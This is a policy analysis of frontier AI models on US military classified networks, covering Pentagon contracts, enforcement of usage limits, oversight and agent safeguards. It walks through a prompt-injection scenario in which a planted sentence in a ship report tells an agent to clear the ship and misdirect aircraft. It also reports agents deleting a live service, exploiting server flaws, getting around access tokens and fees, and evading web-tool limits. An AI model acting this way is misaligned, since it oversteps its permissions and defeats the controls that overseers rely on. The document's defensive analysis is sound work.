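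OpenAI argues that its limits are easier to enforce than those of other developers, which it says weakened their safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. The evidence about Claude Gov supports this description of other developers. OpenAI promises to run its own safety software, including classifiers, and to keep cleared engineers and safety researchers involved. It says this will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. It also says it is confident "this cannot happen" when asked whether the Pentagon could use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

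The contract language that OpenAI published doesn't support that much confidence. It allows the Pentagon to use the models "for all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Senator Warren (2026) points out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, sets a standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Pentagon wrote and can revise.

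OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes wouldn't loosen it. The published excerpt cites the directive by its date, January 25, 2023, when it requires testing of autonomous systems, but the clause on human control has no date. The excerpt doesn't show whether later changes could loosen that clause, though the full contract might.

OpenAI also says that its cloud-only rule excludes fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model on the weapon itself. That is true of a drone that has to keep fighting after an enemy jams its radio, but a model in a data center could choose the targets and send the list to simpler software on the drones. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to rely on the contract and its own classifiers.

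The original surveillance terms prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. An addition on March 2 strengthened them by barring intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and explicitly covering data bought from companies, which closes a large gap. The ban still depends on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". An agency that searched a bulk dataset for a foreigner and learned a good deal about Americans could argue that its surveillance of them was neither intentional nor deliberate. Warren has asked the Pentagon whether its contracts allow such "incidental, non-targeted surveillance".

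The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. By May the NSA was waiting for chips that could run the newest versions of ChatGPT, so it must have had such an agreement, expected one, or planned to get the model some other way.

### Can OpenAI's staff find a breach?

Classifiers inside an enclave are useful only if somebody reads their alerts. Suppose users ask 100,000 questions a day, and 10 of those questions cross a red line. A classifier that catches nine of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces about 1,009 alerts. If each alert takes five minutes to check, finding the nine breaches takes 84 hours of review a day, or 11 people working eight-hour shifts. The reviewers also need clearances and permission to read the documents behind each question.

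OpenAI's contract doesn't make clear that its staff will do this job. The version dated February 27, which Biddle obtained, provides for company engineers to help the military use the system, including at combatant commands. An engineer who is there to help a headquarters use the system is in an awkward position to police that use. The government redacted all of the contract's "System Oversight" section, which could give OpenAI's researchers real access to logs or very little.

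Two other released documents show the Pentagon asking OpenAI to minimize how often its model refuses military requests. The Pentagon and OpenAI both said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract has no such provision. The drafts still show that someone in the negotiations wanted fewer refusals.

OpenAI's stated remedy for a breach is to terminate the contract. That is a severe response to one forbidden search, and a company would hesitate to withdraw a model during a war. Anthropic's experience would give it another reason to hesitate. As Henderson describes the majority's reasoning, a contractor becomes a supply chain risk once it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Anthropic was willing but had no technical means to enforce its restrictions. OpenAI has more technical means, so it could look like the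 greater risk in a similar dispute. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms, which protects the company as long as both sides interpret them the same way.

Amodei called the safety arrangements "safety theater" in an internal memo. The California court's account of the memo comes from a press report. He was writing as a rival, hours after the Pentagon had cut off his company. He went too far, because a blocking classifier can stop some clear violations, which Claude Gov's monitor couldn't do. OpenAI's system is likely to catch a careless user who openly states a forbidden purpose, but it is much less likely to stop an office that has decided, with a lawyer's approval, that its work is legal.

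### What the other companies agreed to

| Company | Permitted use | Publicly known limits | Publicly known enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the dispute | As its usage policy allowed | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | None after delivery |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Three red lines, partly defined by existing law and policy | Its own safety software, cleared staff and termination |
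| Google and xAI | Lawful operational use | None confirmed | None confirmed |
| Microsoft, AWS, Oracle, Nvidia and Reflection | Lawful operational use | None confirmed | None confirmed |

The Pentagon uses the phrase "lawful operational use" for all eight of its May 2026 agreements. At least one company seems to have obtained additional conditions. The Commercial Dispatch, a Mississippi newspaper, carried a report that one company's terms call for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and for respect for constitutional rights. The report relied on an unnamed person and didn't identify the company.

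The documents Biddle obtained on Google and xAI contain no oversight section like OpenAI's. This is weak evidence that the two companies lack one, because the government hadn't yet released their contracts for classified networks. Google dropped its ban on using AI for weapons and surveillance in 2025. The Miami Herald reported that hundreds of Google employees later urged the company to refuse classified work, warning that harmful use could happen without their knowledge.

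Developers of open-weight models have even less control. Anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and the developer's only protection is the license. The Pentagon is interested in such models, which would let it avoid any vendor's limits if it accepted a model that may be less capable.

### The case for leaving limits to the government

If a developer may forbid a lawful military operation, a private company is making public policy. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut a program's budget or change the law, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. Another company with worse values could claim the same right. A developer might also refuse to support an ally it disliked, or give in to pressure from customers in a hostile country.

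A second reason is military planning, because a commander needs to know before a battle that the equipment will work. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) points to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the vendor of an essential system reserves control over lawful uses. He accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief on the Pentagon's side, but the difficulty he describes would exist under any administration. An officer using models from three vendors would have to remember what each one forbids, and might have to interpret a vague term such as "mass surveillance" in the middle of a crisis.

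This argument is strongest on surveillance, because legislatures and courts should decide how far the government may search its citizens' data. Anthropic may well be right that the law is out of date, but that is a reason for Congress to change it. A restriction in a company's contract is a poor substitute for a law because it ends when the agency changes vendors. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic within months, so the restriction now protects Americans only to the extent that other companies have adopted similar terms.

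The argument is weaker on weapons, where Anthropic was also making a claim about its product. A helicopter maker can specify how much weight its aircraft may carry without claiming authority over the army. If Claude often misidentified vehicles, Anthropic might know this before the Pentagon did. The military could reasonably overrule a warning from Anthropic, but it should have to run its own tests first.

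Respecting elected authority also doesn't require a supplier to sell on the government's terms. The Pentagon could have let the contract end and bought from someone else, as Lin noted. Its further measures, such as the order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic, did little to protect the chain of command, but they gave other companies a strong reason not to object in the future.

The government is therefore right that it should have the final decision on lawful operations. But if vendors can't set the limits, someone else has to check that the government obeys the law, because the "all lawful purposes" standard is only as strict as that check.

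### Who checks the government

Inspectors general are the natural auditors for an enclave because they have cleared staff inside the agencies. They could sample an AI system's logs and ask a lawyer whether each search was legal, which would reveal far more than a contract clause can. Their independence is limited, however, because federal law lets the secretary of defense block an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general to protect national security, although the inspector general must then inform Congress. An audit is impossible if the system erases the questions and answers at the end of each session.

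The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubts that the Pentagon always has the data it needs to monitor proprietary AI systems. It also reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut back department-wide work on testing major weapons and assessing the risk to civilians. Under the 2025 contracts, the Pentagon asks AI companies to forecast the dangers of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told Biddle that this is a conflict of interest and that independent assessors should do the work.

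Congress has the strongest powers but has learned little so far. On July 6, 2026, Senator Warren, who had already written to Hegseth in March, asked him for the full text of all eight May agreements and any terms he had offered to other companies but not to Anthropic. She also asked whether the Pentagon uses AI to select targets and how it checks the results. She set a deadline of July 20 and asked for unclassified answers where possible. A single senator can't compel a reply, but a committee can issue a subpoena or withhold funding, and the intelligence committees can study classified programs in private.

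Lawsuits have revealed more. Biddle's documents came from a Freedom of Information Act suit, and Anthropic's case produced sworn statements about what a developer can see inside a military system. Both kinds of lawsuit are slow and depend on what a judge orders the government to release. Neither shows how anyone has used a model on a classified network.

A useful law could be fairly short. It could require agencies to keep complete logs of how they use frontier models on classified networks, let inspectors general sample those logs without the secretary's permission, and have the results sent to the committees that oversee each agency. Congress could also write its own rules on bulk data about Americans and on autonomous weapons. Those limits would apply to every vendor's model, and the Pentagon couldn't object that a private company had imposed them.

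## What do agencies do with these models, and can agents be trusted there?

The largest classified use that officials discuss openly is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to plan and run operations. Its number of users doubled during 2026, and ChatGPT and Grok have replaced the Anthropic models it used.

### Maven

Maven brings together data that used to sit in separate systems. It includes satellite images, troop records, logistics, the state of supply chains, and objects that software has picked out in drone video (Vincent, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026). The government owns the platform, and a contractor operates it. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. It now also supports budgeting and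 checks on units' readiness (Edwards, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026).

A language model is only one part of Maven. An older kind of AI finds trucks in drone video, while language models such as ChatGPT and Grok answer questions and write text. Officials usually praise the whole system without distinguishing between the two.

James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, told a conference that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The war with Iran caused much of the increase. Since October 1 the Marine Corps has offered accounts to authorized staff at every level of the covered units, and a source told Vincent that the offer includes the Secret and Top Secret versions.

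Stanley credits Maven with helping the military strike 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of that war, or about 340 a day. That count doesn't show how many targets the military would have struck without Maven, how many strikes hit what the planners intended, or how much a language model contributed.

### Intelligence and cyber work

The intelligence agencies publish much less about their results. The NSA probably kept Mythos at least partly for cyber work, given the model's skill at finding software flaws, but the agency hasn't described how it uses the model.

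Cyber work should be easier to evaluate than intelligence analysis. If a model reports a flaw in a program, an engineer can try to exploit it and know the same day whether the report was right. If it predicts that a foreign government will reject a treaty, the agency may wait months to find out, and even a correct prediction could rest on bad reasoning. To test a model on intelligence analysis, an agency could give it old reports and compare its conclusions with what later happened, as long as the outcome wasn't in its training data.

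### A trial on classification

On October 5, 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of AI for classifying information and managing it once classified. The Pentagon has six months to start a small deployment of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of tools from the Air Force. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that officials hope to reduce marking errors and release data that other offices need. The Pentagon also has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. The Pentagon didn't answer questions about which AI models the trial would use.

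If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the "authoritative reference" for all of the Pentagon's original classification decisions. These decisions make information secret in the first place, and several hundred designated officials now make them. Feinberg's phrase could describe a searchable record of those officials' decisions or a system that makes the decisions itself. A record would be fairly safe and would help people apply the same rule to the same fact. But if the system makes the decisions, an official who merely approves its suggestions may not be able to identify or describe the damage a leak would do, as the executive order on classification requires.

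The main attraction of these tools, their scale, is also the main danger. If they marked 99% of the backlog correctly, 1.4 million pages would still be wrong. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that much information isn't sensitive enough for a wrong marking to matter much. He worries more that the Pentagon might share wrongly marked sensitive information with allies before anyone notices, and that adversaries might piece together a secret from many harmless releases. The second problem is hard to catch by checking pages one at a time, because each page could be correctly marked.

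### GenAI.mil as a comparison

Officials publish more about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that Mazol said in September that 1.7 million of the department's three million people had used it and about 500,000 used it almost daily. Roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when the second Trump administration began. A day after Harper's article, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher number from another speech. Mazol's figure may have been out of date, or the two officials may have counted users differently.

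In March 2026 the platform added Agent Designer, a Google tool that lets people build an AI agent by describing what they want in ordinary language. An agent is a model that uses software tools to act over many steps instead of only answering questions. By mid-April users had built more than 103,000 agents and run them 1.1 million times, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks* (2026). That is about 11 runs per agent, and since a popular agent may run thousands of times a week, many of the others were probably experiments that their makers soon abandoned. A Google-sponsored Defense One page, *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, later put the number of agents at more than half a million.

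Some of the most popular agents draft routine staff papers, such as reports on lessons learned from an exercise, which a person is supposed to review. Staff losses are an obvious cause of the demand. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop (2026) that the department had lost "some really, really good people" through its resignation program and still faced pressure to shrink.

### What the figures measure

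| Published figure | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100,000 Maven users | Adoption | Whether their decisions improved |
| 13,000 targets in 38 days | Pace of strikes | Maven's contribution and the error rate |
| 1.7 million GenAI.mil users | Adoption | Time saved and quality of the work |
| 1.1 million agent runs | Use | How often people accepted the result |
| 20 minutes at home against four hours at work | One official's impression | Whether others would find the same |

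None of these measures how well the work was done. A useful test would give two similar teams the same task, let only one use the model, and have experts grade the work without knowing which team produced it. The Pentagon could do this with unclassified staff papers and publish the results.

The last row comes from one of two officials who spoke anonymously to Vincent at a conference in September. This official pays for Claude at home and estimated that it does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The other official was enthusiastic about GenAI.mil but admitted it was "not perfect". That official's staff must run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Such an order will teach people to use the tool, but it also raises the usage figures whether or not the work improves.

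The official who uses Claude at home also complained, "I can't build agents." This seems inconsistent with the figure of 100,000 agents and with the photograph at the top of the same article, which shows the platform's task force teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor to build agents that July. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes the same team's work with Army units such as the 82nd Airborne Division.

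The official most likely meant something more ambitious by "agent". The official also complained that GenAI.mil has no API (the interface through which other programs can call a model) and can't work inside an email inbox. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* advertises assistants that take in various data sources and carry out multi-step tasks. Such an assistant can turn notes into a report without being able to open the user's email, find the notes and send the report. People can build agents on GenAI.mil, but apparently not agents that work across an office's other systems.

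In Kelly's *Gemini for Government* (2026), Google describes Agent Designer as a tool for unclassified work. Mazol expects frontier models to spread to the Secret and Top Secret networks and to special access programs, and agents will presumably follow.

Computing power may limit agents before policy does. The two-server installation estimated earlier had memory for about 50 long conversations, so 50 agents working around the clock could leave no room for analysts. Stanley said the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity". According to Harper, the Pentagon has asked Congress to fund AI Arsenal, a program that would pay for government-owned data centers and containers of computers near the front.

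### What an agent needs

A chatbot on a secret network needs a user's question and perhaps some documents, while an agent also needs several other things, each of which gives it a new way to do harm.

An agent needs permission to use tools, which might search a database, run a short program or create a document. The model only writes text, and ordinary software around it turns requests in that text into actions. That software can also block a request, so it is the best place to enforce limits.

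An agent should have its own identity. If it borrows an officer's login, it can open everything the officer can, and administrators can't tell from the log which of them deleted a file. With a separate account, administrators can give the agent fewer rights and switch it off without locking the officer out.

Many agents save notes so they can resume work in a later session. On a classified network, these notes need the same classification markings as the documents they draw on. They can also preserve a mistake long after the document that caused it has been removed.

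An agent usually needs access to several systems. Each system's owner may have approved a connection that looks harmless on its own, but together the connections could let the agent copy a name from a restricted personnel file into an order that hundreds of people read.

### An example: from an incoming report to a tasking order

Suppose an agent works for a naval watch officer on a Secret network. It reads incoming reports about suspicious ships. For each report, it looks up the ship's recent movements in a tracking database and the available patrol aircraft in a readiness database. It then drafts a tasking order to send an aircraft to inspect the ship.

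At 4 a.m., a report arrives that a freighter has stopped above an undersea cable. The agent finds that the ship made a similar stop last week and picks an aircraft with enough fuel and a working radar. It has a draft ready in two minutes, while the officer might have needed half an hour.

| Step | What could go wrong | Ordinary safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the report | The text contains a planted instruction | Extract fixed facts with a model that has no tools |
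| Queries the tracking database | Its account can also change records | Least privilege: read-only access to the relevant area |
| Queries the readiness database | It uses a record that is 14 hours old | Show the record and its time beside the draft |
| Runs a short program to compare routes | The program damages other files | A sandbox, closed off from other systems |
| Saves notes for the next shift | A false note misleads later runs | Expiry dates and a link to the source |
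| Drafts the order | It names the wrong ship or aircraft | Human approval; the agent can't send orders |
| Finishes | Nobody can reconstruct what it did | A log of every tool request that it can't edit |

The least familiar of these dangers is prompt injection, which means planting a command in material that a model is supposed to treat only as information. It works because the model receives its real instructions and the report as one sequence of text and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart.

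The freighter's owners may guess that the Americans intercept their messages. They could add a sentence telling automated systems to record the ship as cleared and send any aircraft to a position 200 miles south. An agent might obey that sentence, whereas a human analyst would find it suspicious, which would itself be valuable intelligence.

One defense is to divide the work between two models. A model with no tools reads the report and fills in a form with the ship's name, position and time. The agent, which can query databases, sees only the form, so the planted sentence doesn't reach it. This fails if the form has a box for general remarks, since the sentence could end up there. It also doesn't protect against false data. If the report gives a false position in the normal place, the form will repeat it, and the agent has to compare it with other sources as an analyst would.

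Least privilege means giving an account only the rights its task requires. It is the most dependable safeguard here because it works even when the model is completely fooled. An agent with read-only access can't erase the freighter's track, however persuasive the planted sentence is. But it can still reveal what it reads, so, as with document retrieval, it should also have no rights that the officer it works for lacks.

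Ordinary mistakes will probably be more common than attacks. If the agent takes 12 steps for each report and gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 89% of its drafts will be free of mistakes. In a shift with 200 reports, about 23 drafts would contain a mistake. Many of the mistakes would be trivial, but the officer can't tell which ones without checking.

Human approval tends to weaken at the checking stage. If 200 drafts arrive in a 12-hour shift, the officer gets one about every three and a half minutes. An officer who has found nothing wrong in the last 30 may start approving them after a glance, and the log will still record a human approval for each one. The unit could let the agent prepare only as many orders as the officer has time to check and leave the rest in a queue. It could also insert a few deliberately faulty drafts, clearly recorded and blocked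 from release, to test whether the officer catches them.

### How agents behaved in 2026

Public evidence about agents comes mostly from commercial systems and tests. Breaking Defense recounts a case in which an Amazon agent called Kiro reportedly decided that the best way to upgrade a piece of software was to delete it and start again. It didn't need human approval to do so, and the service was down for 13 hours. The agent's permissions were as much at fault as its judgment, since a new employee normally couldn't delete a working service alone.

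Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) reports that Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Claude also got around restrictions on data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Some cases involved websites of federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and briefed the White House.

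Most of these were attempts to finish an assigned task in a way nobody had approved. That is a particular problem in an enclave, where the agent often can't see why a request was blocked. An agent that gets an "access denied" message may try to get around it, whereas a junior analyst would know to stop and ask.

The report describes selected cases, so it doesn't give a failure rate that an agency could use. An earlier investigation, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), looked at far more material. It examined four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but an outside partner had misconfigured the test and left it connected. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed one of the four cases. A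 wider search of roughly 481 million records found no other case as serious.

The figure of four in 481 million is less reassuring than it sounds, because most of those records probably gave the model no opportunity to reach a real system. People were wrong about whether a network was isolated, and an AI agent searching the logs missed a serious incident. Anyone who runs agents in an enclave should therefore test the isolation directly and shouldn't rely on a single automated review of the logs.

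Models also went beyond their testers' limits in other cybersecurity evaluations that year, according to Fortune (2026) and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

### What an air gap stops

An air gap would have prevented some of this behavior, because an agent on an isolated network can't reach a public website. It would do much less to prevent such behavior within the isolated network.

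| Behavior in Anthropic's October report | On an air-gapped network |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw to run commands on a server | Possible on any internal server with such a flaw |
| Submitting a sensitive form | Impossible on public sites; possible with internal requests and orders |
| Getting around a token or fee to reach data | Possible wherever internal access controls are weak |
| Using link-shortening services | Impossible with public services |

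Secret networks may even be easier to damage from inside. Patches arrive late, so old flaws last longer. Administrators may have left internal services loosely protected because they assumed everyone on the network has a clearance. The data is also more valuable. An agent that corrupted a readiness database could ground aircraft or clear a faulty one to fly, without sending any data outside the network.

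Planted instructions can cross an air gap in intercepted messages. The air gap does make theft by prompt injection harder, because an agent that obeys a command to send secrets abroad has no direct connection to send them over. But the secrets could still leave in an unclassified summary that passes through a cross-domain solution, so an agent that reads hostile material shouldn't also be able to prepare files for release.

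On this evidence, an agency can reasonably let an agent read, search and draft on a secret network if its account has narrow rights and a person has time to check the result. Letting it change shared records or send orders unsupervised is much harder to justify, because this saves a few minutes per order and a mistake could endanger a crew. Defending a network against a fast cyberattack may be an exception, because waiting for approval could do more harm than a wrong but reversible action, such as disconnecting one computer.

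Pentagon officials tend to see delay as the bigger danger. Breaking Defense reports that Andrew Mapes, then the acting principal deputy in the Pentagon's AI office, called adopting new technology a "race" in which the military couldn't take five to 10 years over each step. That is a good argument for fielding drafting agents soon. It is a weaker argument for giving them broad permissions, because an administrator can restrict an account in minutes or hours.

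### Who tests the models

A testing center in the Commerce Department evaluates some models before release. In May 2026 it reached agreements to do this with Google, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The center has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its staff have begun reporting informally to a White House office, which has raised doubts about the center's independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

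The White House also has a testing program, which began with an executive order in June. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Agencies then measure the model's hacking ability against a classified benchmark. The program is voluntary and reportedly leaves out open models, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

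That August, Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reported that officials and companies were working on secret safety measures while lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) had reported the day before that the White House planned to show the details only to participating companies. Five Democratic senators asked which agencies would decide whether a model is a security risk and whether independent experts would take part. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was completed in August but remained unpublished.

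Some secrecy is justified, since a published hacking test would help attackers measure their own tools. But an authorizing official in a small agency may be unable to find out which tests a model passed. Even with the results, the official wouldn't know whether the model will pick the right aircraft for the watch officer, because a hacking test only measures whether it can do things like break into a server.

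Robert Malpass, a deputy chief in the Pentagon's AI office, said a team there had been working on how to evaluate the safety and reliability of workflows that include AI, but the team's methods and results aren't public. When reporters ask about the safety of agents on GenAI.mil, officials point to the platform's IL5 authorization, which mainly shows that it protects data. In May the administration was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI for federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

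A good test before classified use would run the whole agent, with its tools and permissions, on a copy of the network filled with invented records. Testers would plant instructions in some reports and errors in some databases. If 3,000 realistic trials in a row produce no serious mistake, the agency can be about 95% confident that the true rate of such mistakes is below one in 1,000. Grading the trials at five minutes each would take 250 hours.

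This calculation assumes that the trials resemble real work, and a clever adversary will look for cases the trials left out. The agency would also have to repeat at least part of the test for every new model, and the Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of release. Five graders could finish in under two weeks, so the agency could test a model and still meet that target if it hired the graders in advance.

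### Human judgment and the use of force

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires weapons to perform reliably under realistic conditions. The directive doesn't ban any particular weapon, as Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of its 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023).

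In 2026 the Pentagon said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive's standard of "appropriate" judgment is looser. It could mean approving each shot, or deciding in advance where and when a weapon may choose its own targets.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also doesn't apply to autonomous cyberspace capabilities or to systems that aren't weapon systems, both of which matter for enclaves. An agent that ranks targets or drafts a strike order doesn't fire anything, so it probably falls outside the directive's special reviews. The officer who orders the strike must still follow the law of war, and the Pentagon holds that officer and the chain of command responsible. But the policy doesn't specify how carefully the officer must check the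 agent's work.

NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. Senator Gallego's office said the stated purpose was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The deadline passed on September 3, 2026, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the revision. Gallego (2026) worried in a letter to Hegseth that the revision might shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Just Security published an argument for tightening the definitions instead, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "agentic warfare" interchangeably.

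The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put the human judgment standard into law. Its draft of the 2027 defense bill would also require that commanders can exercise "ultimate human responsibility", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The law would stop a future defense secretary from dropping the standard, but not from interpreting it loosely. Allied standards also leave room for interpretation. Britain refers to "context-appropriate human involvement" and NATO to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army site.

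How much judgment officers can apply to each target depends on staffing. Reviewing 340 targets a day for ten minutes each takes 57 hours of work, or five people on 12-hour shifts. If a proper check takes two hours, because someone has to find recent images and confirm what a building is used for, the same number of targets requires 57 people. A faster planning system therefore needs more reviewers, unless commanders accept less scrutiny of each target.
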